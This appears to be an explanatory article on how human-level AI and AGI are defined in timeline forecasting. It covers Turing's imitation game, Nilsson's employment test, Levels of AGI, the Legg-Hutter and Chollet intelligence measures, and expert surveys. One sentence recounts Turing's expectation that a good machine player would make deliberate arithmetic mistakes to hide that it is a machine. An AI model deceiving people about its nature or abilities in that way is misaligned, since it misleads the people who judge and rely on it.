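# How human-level intelligence is defined and used in AI timeline forecasting

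## What a forecast of human-level AI has to specify

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches people over some stated range of tasks or abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across many domains, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Researchers have been guessing since the 1950s when such AI would arrive. A forecast of its arrival is called a timeline, and it usually assigns probabilities to years.

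In an early survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that a machine able to do most human professions would exist. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, gives the middle answers as 2024, 2050 and 2070. A forecaster's median year is their 50% answer, the date by which the machine is as likely as not to exist. A group's median year is the middle one of its members' 50% answers, here 2050. The average of those answers was later, 2072, because a few very late dates raise an average but not the middle answer.

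A forecast of human-level AI in 2050 means little unless it specifies what has to exist in that year, in terms that other people could check. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced this problem in a contract that gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI arrived. The companies needed a way to tell when it had. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, but the panel would still have needed a definition to apply. The clause lasted until April 2026, according to a history of it by the software developer Simon Willison.

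### From the imitation game to the employment test

The mathematician Alan Turing met the same difficulty before AI had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" because, if the words had their ordinary meaning, the answer would seem to depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing the answers kept looks, voice and physical skill from affecting the result.

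Turing also made a forecast that anyone could have checked in 2000, because he specified a date, a judge, a duration and a pass mark. He wrote that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The forecast's weakness is that the game measures resemblance to a person. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thought in a way very unlike a human, and he expected a good machine player to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away.

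Other researchers treated success at a single hard task as a sign that human-level AI had arrived or was near. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives examples. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, and as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but the programs that did so could do little besides play chess.

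The term AGI arose in reaction to such narrow successes. A Stack Exchange answer traces it to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a word for AI that could rival the brain and replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Other people spread the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and his former employee Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". He liked the echo of the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but admitted that "general" was a problem because no real system is good at everything.

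At that time, the people who used the term "AGI" were a small, unfashionable community. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), describes them as holding out through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when people who talked of building thinking machines risked ridicule. He also points out that a machine's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A forecaster who uses the term "AGI" therefore has to specify both how broad the machine's abilities must be and how good.

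In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do. An extract in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* includes his measure of progress, the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample list includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) took the sample from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs, so a machine that could do 300 of them would score about 20%. Some colleagues might object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. Nilsson replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of them.

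Nilsson's machine has to match a whole workforce, which no single human does. MIRI suggested turning his test into a set of vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence, and noted that probably nobody could pass a long list of them. The phrase "human-level" can mean matching a whole workforce or matching any one worker, which is much easier.

### Five choices

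The employment test and the imitation game differ on almost everything a definition has to settle. A forecaster must specify which people the machine has to match, on which tasks, on what share of those tasks, and under what conditions. The forecaster must also specify whether the machine only has to be possible, has to be in use, or has to have changed society.

A forecast has to specify which people AI is being compared with. Müller and Bostrom asked about a "typical human". Muehlhauser narrowed this to the median-skilled person who is paid to do the job, and suggested the 90th-percentile worker for anyone worried about losing control of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists an even higher standard, under which AI must equal or beat the best human professionals at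 virtually all cognitive tasks. Software that drafts contracts as well as a median paralegal would meet Muehlhauser's median standard for that task but not the standard in the RAND report.

A forecast has to specify which tasks the AI must be able to do. Nilsson's test includes physical abilities, which Turing's excluded. The RAND report's standard of outperforming experts covers only cognitive work, roughly what a person could do remotely through a computer. Anyone who expects robots to lag behind software should forecast a later date, perhaps much later, for Nilsson's test than for a test of desk work. Some definitions also exclude tasks for which being human is the qualification. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that surveys AI experts, gives serving on a jury as an example.

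A forecast has to specify what share of occupations AI must be able to take over. AI Impacts argues that "all economically useful skills" is too high a bar. In its example, machines wait at table perfectly well, but a few customers simply prefer human waiters. On a strict reading, AI has not fully replaced people in that job and so is not yet human-level, although those customers' preference makes almost no difference to anything else. Muehlhauser set his bar at 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, and thought 70% might suit someone interested in the job market.

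The share also matters because AI has uneven abilities, far above people's in some areas and far below them in others. By the time a machine reaches human standard in the last few occupations, it will probably be vastly better than people in most of the rest, so the consequences that make the forecast interesting may arrive well before the forecast event.

A forecast has to specify the conditions under which a machine counts as human-level, including its cost, its training time and whether it can have help. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts. It might, if the concern is what the machine could do or how governments would react to it. It does not count for predicting wages, because no employer would buy it. Muehlhauser allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the human worker, so one replacing someone on $30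 an hour could cost $300,000 an hour. He also capped its training for each job at six months. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers specify "unaided machines". Quality and price can also trade off, as in AI Impacts' example of an AI that replaces every hairdresser with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts.

A forecast has to specify whether it predicts when human-level AI will be possible, when it will be in use, or when it will change society. Nilsson first wrote as if machines had to be doing human jobs. Later in the same paper, he decided that being able to automate them was enough, partly because many of the jobs would disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips had. AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, the target in most expert surveys, includes the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

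Few forecasters specify all of this. Muehlhauser complained that the surveys he was reviewing might have been "trying to forecast radically different things", which left him unsure how to combine their results.

### Two definitions that pull apart

The best-known corporate definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It closely resembles the employment test but is less detailed. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages earned, and physical labour makes up a different share of each. OpenAI set no limit on cost and did not specify whether the humans are average workers or experts. In the company's more recent statement of principles, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but does not define AGI.

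Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy's grant-making as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This short definition makes no comparison with people. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, from AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. The entry also quotes a more detailed definition by Karnofsky, in which one of several alternative criteria does compare AI with people. AI meets that criterion if it can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology. Open Philanthropy later stressed that it meant a much more extreme change than people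 usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution", and put the chance of developing such AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

Human-level AI and transformative AI could each arrive without the other. A human-level system might stay inside the laboratory that built it, or cost too much to run, and so not transform society. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers how AI could change society drastically without matching human cognition. One of its examples is mass surveillance, which already seemed feasible and might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments' control over dissent, though even that would be a much smaller change than the industrial revolution. The drawback of defining AI by its effects is that they take time to show. Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, and a forecast of another one may take a long time to settle.

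The definitions settle different choices and leave different ones open:

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | What share | Conditions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | A person answering naturally | Typed conversation | Not applicable | Five minutes, average interrogator | Possible |
| Nilsson's employment test | People who do the jobs | Paid jobs, physical ones included | A fraction, to track progress | Not stated | Possible, after his revision |
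| Muehlhauser's version | Median-skilled paid worker | Listed US occupations | 95% | Six months' training, up to 10,000 times the cost | Possible |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | "Most" | High autonomy | Possible, by implication |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI (short definition) | None | None | None | None | Changing society |

### Why 2030 and 2045 can both be right

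The last column accounts for some of the widest gaps between published dates. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. Capability existence comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security on a large scale.

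Computer scientists tend to forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists tend to forecast when it will transform the economy. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because AGI could exist in 2030 and take fifteen years to reorganise the economy. That would be faster than electricity, which took two to four decades after its first adoption to raise productivity across American manufacturing. The comparison may mislead, as the RAND report warns. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas software spreads through existing data centres, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also speed up its own adoption.

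The choice of stage affects policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to the capability date, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, but would let labour and education policy wait for signs of economic change. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

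Some disputes remain even after forecasts are sorted by stage. If one person expects the capability itself in 2030 and another expects the same capability in 2045, at least one is wrong. Sarma and colleagues find many such disagreements, including between people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

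## Theory: whether the definitions contain an account of human thinking

Hardly any definitions of "human-level" rest on a theory of how people think, although the phrase compares a machine with people. Some definitions measure the work a machine can do, as Nilsson's employment test does. Others list mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and compare a machine's score on each with people's scores. A third group defines intelligence as the ability to learn, or to cope with situations that nobody prepared the machine for.

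If a machine that works nothing like a mind could meet a definition of human-level intelligence, that definition contains no account of how people think. The philosopher Ned Block described a test case, which Legg and Hutter discuss in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Block's machine passes the Turing test by looking up its replies in a table of stored answers. The table would be far too large to build, but it is logically possible. The machine would converse as well as a person without doing anything that most people would call thinking.

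### Work done, graded by level

Block's machine qualifies under the definitions based on work if its table covers that work. Sarma and colleagues' main definition is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, except that a system only has to match people, not outperform them. It emphasises measurable performance. An employer who receives a sound contract does not need to know how the machine drafted it. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" is an extreme case that gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million.

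*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest defence of ignoring a machine's inner workings. The researchers reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind and objected to those that depend on internal processes. They thought the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a machine that really understands things and has other mental states, was an impractical target because scientists have no agreed method for detecting attributes such as consciousness. They objected to Gubrud's 1997 requirement that AI rival the brain in complexity because transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, had succeeded without learning in a human-like way.

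Their first principle for a good definition is therefore to judge capabilities rather than processes. An AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. They allow that research into the internal workings of neural networks might one day make it practical to measure processes too. Their other principles settle several of a forecaster's choices. Physical tasks are optional, a system counts once it has the ability even if nobody deploys it, and the tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than a standard test.

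Levels of AGI grades systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. Its grid has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level, classed as either narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Crowdsourced human workers |
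| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

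From level 2 upwards, the reference human is an adult who has the relevant skill, so a machine that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

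The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could do such a wide range of things. On the grid, that claim amounts to Emerging AGI, while the threshold in OpenAI's charter better fits Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. Someone who forecasts "AGI" without giving a level could mean either.

The framework does not list the tasks, and Morris and colleagues declined to set the share of them that a system has to pass, such as 90%. They expected the right share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people fail at plenty of tasks and are still generally intelligent. They did insist on some abilities that concern a system's own thinking, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, so the table in Block's machine would have to contain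 answers to questions that the testers had not yet invented. Such a table would be hard to build in practice, but a machine that had one would pass.

### Lists of mental abilities

Lists of abilities look more like a theory of how the mind works, because they come from the study of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Another definition takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate.

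Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the percentage of people each machine beats on each of ten faculties. This produces a profile instead of a single score. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

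Their reference human differs from the one in Levels of AGI, although Morris, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. Their human sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Most such adults cannot program. A machine could therefore easily beat the median member of this sample on a programming task and still fall well short of the median programmer, the standard for Competent on the Levels of AGI grid.

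Despite its origins, the list describes what people can do, not how they do it. Burnell and colleagues say they are agnostic about mechanism. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter in machines, and that machines will probably have processes that people lack. A machine that stored and retrieved information completely unlike the way people do could still get full marks for memory, and in principle Block's machine could too.

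The list does make one assumption about minds, that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. The history of chess gives reason to doubt this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) recalls that Allen Newell expected chess to require planning, several kinds of learning and complex perception. It does in people, but Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and its designers learned little about human thought.

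Intelligence tests have the same weakness. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in the tests, but its programmer, Thomas Evans, had in effect worked out the solution himself and written it into the program. Legg and Hutter point out that a collection of such special-purpose programs might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so a few tests reveal a lot about a person's other abilities, but the same correlations may not hold in a machine.

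Burnell and colleagues try to guard against this with private test questions, several formats for each faculty and independent checks. They also make the testable prediction that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can. If a machine with poor attention scores did every ordinary job well, attention would not belong on a list of what human-level AI needs.

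### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to people. They collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. A game, a job or an exam can all take this form. The agent's intelligence is

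Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
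- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up the results", and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the next one. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that expect simple patterns.

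Suppose only two environments existed. One is a game that Legg and Hutter describe, in which the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the rewards halve each round. The other is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. Suppose also that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the alternating game and 10 bits for chess (real ones would be much longer), so the weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that always wins but repeats one action in the alternating game scores 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that soon spots the alternating pattern might earn 0.2 in that game and 0.1 at chess, for a score of 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.025. By this measure, the simple learner is about 26 times as intelligent as the chess computer.

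Block's machine would do very well by Legg and Hutter's formula, and they accept this. If a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They respond similarly to Searle, who argued that a machine could appear intelligent without understanding anything. They reply that the formula already counts understanding if it improves performance, and they see no practical reason to worry about it if it makes no measurable difference.

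Because the definition leaves people out, nobody knows where they would come on its scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. To define human-level AI with the formula, a forecaster would first have to estimate a human score, and there is no agreed way to do that.

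The weights are also a problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose the reference machine in the example above had the rules of chess built in, so that chess took 2 bits and the alternating game took 12. The chess computer would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.025, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change but expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem was worse than that, and concluded that intelligence on this definition is "entirely subjective".

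*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the measure depends almost completely on simple environments. Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet together they hardly affect the score. Most tasks that employers pay for are probably that complex.

### Learning a lot from a little

Chollet also defines intelligence as something close to learning, but he considers how the machine got its skill. A developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

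Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over a stated range of tasks. In simplified form, the formula is the average over those tasks of

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the amount of relevant new information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge or from the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If a rule that fits the training examples also works in the final test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

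Two systems might reach the same skill, counted as 1, on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, their scores are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. The system that needed less experience is twice as intelligent by this measure, even though both are equally skilled.

Block's machine scores nothing under Chollet's definition, because its table contained all the solutions from the beginning. Chollet attributes the intelligence to whoever filled in the table, not to the program that stores the answers. Any mechanism that learned efficiently enough would qualify, even if it did not think like a person.

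People enter the definition in two other ways, the first of which is the range of tasks. Chollet argues that human intelligence is general only in the sense that a fit person's body is. An athlete can run, swim and climb, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but do worse than a very crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest one. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and cannot manage it in four. Since no intelligence is suited to every conceivable task, Chollet thinks it makes sense to measure AI only over a chosen range, and that the human range is the one people can recognise and care about. He explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence without reference to people.

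The other human element is a list of inborn assumptions. To compare learners fairly, a tester has to know what each began with. Chollet takes the human starting point from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, which has four parts:

- Objects hold together, do not vanish or appear from nowhere, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
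- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

A fair test would rely only on these four things, and not on anything people have to learn, such as words, arrows or chess. Chollet's test, ARC, uses puzzles on small grids.

This is the most psychology in any of these definitions, but it is a theory of what people know at birth, not of how they think. Chollet leaves human learning strategies off the list because he considers them the intelligence that the test should measure. The four assumptions are also not especially human, since Chollet notes that other primates largely share them. The list may also be wrong. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not established exactly what is innate, and if people are born with something the list omits, they have an unfair advantage in the test. *On the link between conscious function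 and general intelligence* (2022) nonetheless accepts the four as a reasonable way to narrow down which tasks matter.

The claim that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence is more open to dispute. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet calls his definition useful and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

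Chollet's definition could give forecasters a very different date from a definition based on work. A company might train a system on millions of examples of every office job, until it did most of them better than the staff. That system could meet the standard in OpenAI's charter for those jobs and still score low on Chollet's measure. The low score would not help an economist predict wages, but it would help someone predict how the system would cope with a job that did not exist during its training.

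### Adapting with limited resources

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed another definition based on learning. Legg and Hutter quote him as defining intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Michael Timothy Bennett builds on this idea in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist fits Wang's definition because she does not know the answer in advance, cannot run every experiment, and has to decide which ones to try.

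Legg and Hutter think it is a mistake to include limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if every possible agent has limited resources, there is no need to mention them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to say that the resulting immensely powerful machines were not intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

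The rat example is persuasive about the everyday meaning of the word. But unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, Wang's condition excludes Block's machine, which needs an impossible amount of storage and never adapts to anything. The condition also applies to all real minds, human or otherwise, so it still contains nothing specific to human thinking.

Using a scientist as the standard changes which human the system is compared with. A system could make discoveries in physics but be unable to do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list, such as roofer's helper or home health aide, and another could do most existing jobs without discovering anything. A forecast of an artificial scientist bears more directly on how fast research will go than on employment.

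### Is "human" a fixed standard?

Every definition except Legg and Hutter's and Wang's uses people as a standard in some way. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human" is not a definite standard. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them or agreed way to combine the results. Majumdar adds that humans are not general, since they do well on the tasks their surroundings prepared them for and badly on others, such as large-scale arithmetic.

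Majumdar instead proposes calling a system an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The same system can then be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Majumdar proves this with a system that does one task well and another badly, which qualifies if the mix consists entirely of the first task but not if it consists entirely of the second. Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them.

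A forecaster can meet that last condition. Muehlhauser's definition specifies the occupations, the workers and the maximum cost, and Burnell and colleagues describe the sample of adults they would test. Other choices would also be reasonable, but a forecast needs only a stated standard. Similarly, "normal" blood pressure varies with age and health, so doctors say whose blood pressure they mean. Majumdar's argument defeats the idea of AGI as an absolute property that a machine either has or lacks, but it doesn't defeat a forecast with a stated reference human and a stated set of tasks.

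The fact that humans are specialised doesn't help Majumdar's case either. Chollet starts from the same premise and concludes the opposite, that humans are a necessary frame of reference because a measure of intelligence has to be about some limited range of tasks.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. This would be serious for forecasters, because the tasks in an economy change constantly. However, the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows a system to fail 5% of the time, and the system currently never fails, then no change affecting less than 5% of the mix can disqualify it. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system that is already close to the allowed failure rate. A related theorem, on robustness to altered tasks, holds only if the definition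 allows no failures.

The most technical part of the paper is a proof that no program can examine the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. Similar results hold for many questions about what software does, and engineers still test software. Forecasters need to specify a test that would settle their forecast, but it doesn't have to work infallibly for every possible machine.

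### A proof that learning cannot get there

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that nobody can feasibly produce human-like cognition by training a machine on data. If they are right, forecasts that extrapolate from today's methods predict something that will not happen.

They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for. She must find a program that, somewhat more often than chance, behaves as a person might in a given situation. They then prove that a practical method for finding one would also solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them becomes impractically long as they get bigger. Unless that belief is wrong, the engineer has no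 practical method.

Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof assumes without justification that the pairs of situations and behaviours could follow practically any pattern. Human behaviour follows a particular pattern, which may be much easier to learn than the hardest possible one. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and the proof would have to allow for each learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

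Guerzhoy's reply is convincing, because problems that are intractable in general often have easy cases. For example, nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the shortest route through a set of points, but Chollet cites evidence that people solve small versions quickly and almost perfectly. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no practical method can learn every conceivable pattern of behaviour, but not that human behaviour is among the patterns such methods cannot learn.

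Even if the proof were repaired, it would threaten some definitions more than others. The proof concerns machines that behave as people do, which is what Turing's game measures. A program can pass Nilsson's test by doing a paralegal's job acceptably, even if it works in a way no paralegal would.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) see the many possible definitions of AGI as a problem. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, they argue that the term makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they do not. They say a goal this vague also encourages bad science, because no experiment can show whether a project is getting closer to it. It also lets political choices about what AI should be for pass as technical ones, and lets developers put off hard questions about what a system should do, and for whom, by promising that it will eventually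 do everything. They recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

The best answer is that a bad goal may still be important to forecast. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and governments have to plan for the possibility that they succeed, whether or not they should be trying. Morris and colleagues can also reply that their levels supply some of the missing precision. They consider large-scale job losses likely at Expert AGI, and many of the most extreme dangers more likely from Exceptional AGI upwards. This is more useful to a regulator than a single date for "AGI".

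This answer does not resolve the complaint about politics, because somebody has to choose the tasks, and the choice expresses a view about which human activities matter. Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's focus on economic value because it may miss artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. That focus also leaves out most of the work of bringing up children, which parents do unpaid.

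## Surveys of AI researchers: how the wording moves the date

People who answer a survey about human-level AI usually see only a sentence or two describing it, much less than Muehlhauser's definition contains, and have to fill in the rest. AI Impacts has three times randomly assigned AI researchers to one of two questions about events that should happen at almost the same time. The two groups' dates were between 69 and 104 years apart.

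Those surveys took place in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who leads them, ran a fourth in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its forecasts are now out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. More current forecasts come from expert panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The older surveys are still the best evidence of how much a forecast depends on the question.

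### Most professions, as well as a typical human

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term that most later surveys use. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed four groups: the hundred most-cited AI scientists, attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI in Oxford, and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

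Müller and Bostrom used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "human-level intelligence" because they thought it elusive and likely to put some experts off, and "artificial general intelligence" because it was already associated with a particular camp.

This wording was still ambiguous. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could do only the most common jobs might replace most workers while leaving most professions unaffected.

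The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, with 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Attendees of the AGI conferences, who believed that the field should return to pursuing general AI, strongly influenced the 2040 figure because they gave 72 of the 170 replies. Their own median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050.

An earlier and much smaller survey, which Müller and Bostrom describe, had already shown that the date depends on the milestone. At a 2009 conference on AGI, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people about three milestones. The 50% dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research at the level of a Nobel Prize. The same people answered all three questions, so the 15-year range comes from the milestones rather than from differences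 in who replied.

### Every task, or every occupation

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term HLMI for the first AI Impacts survey but defined it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines must do every task instead of most professions, outperform people instead of matching them, and cost less. Grace and colleagues noted that, other things being equal, surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates.

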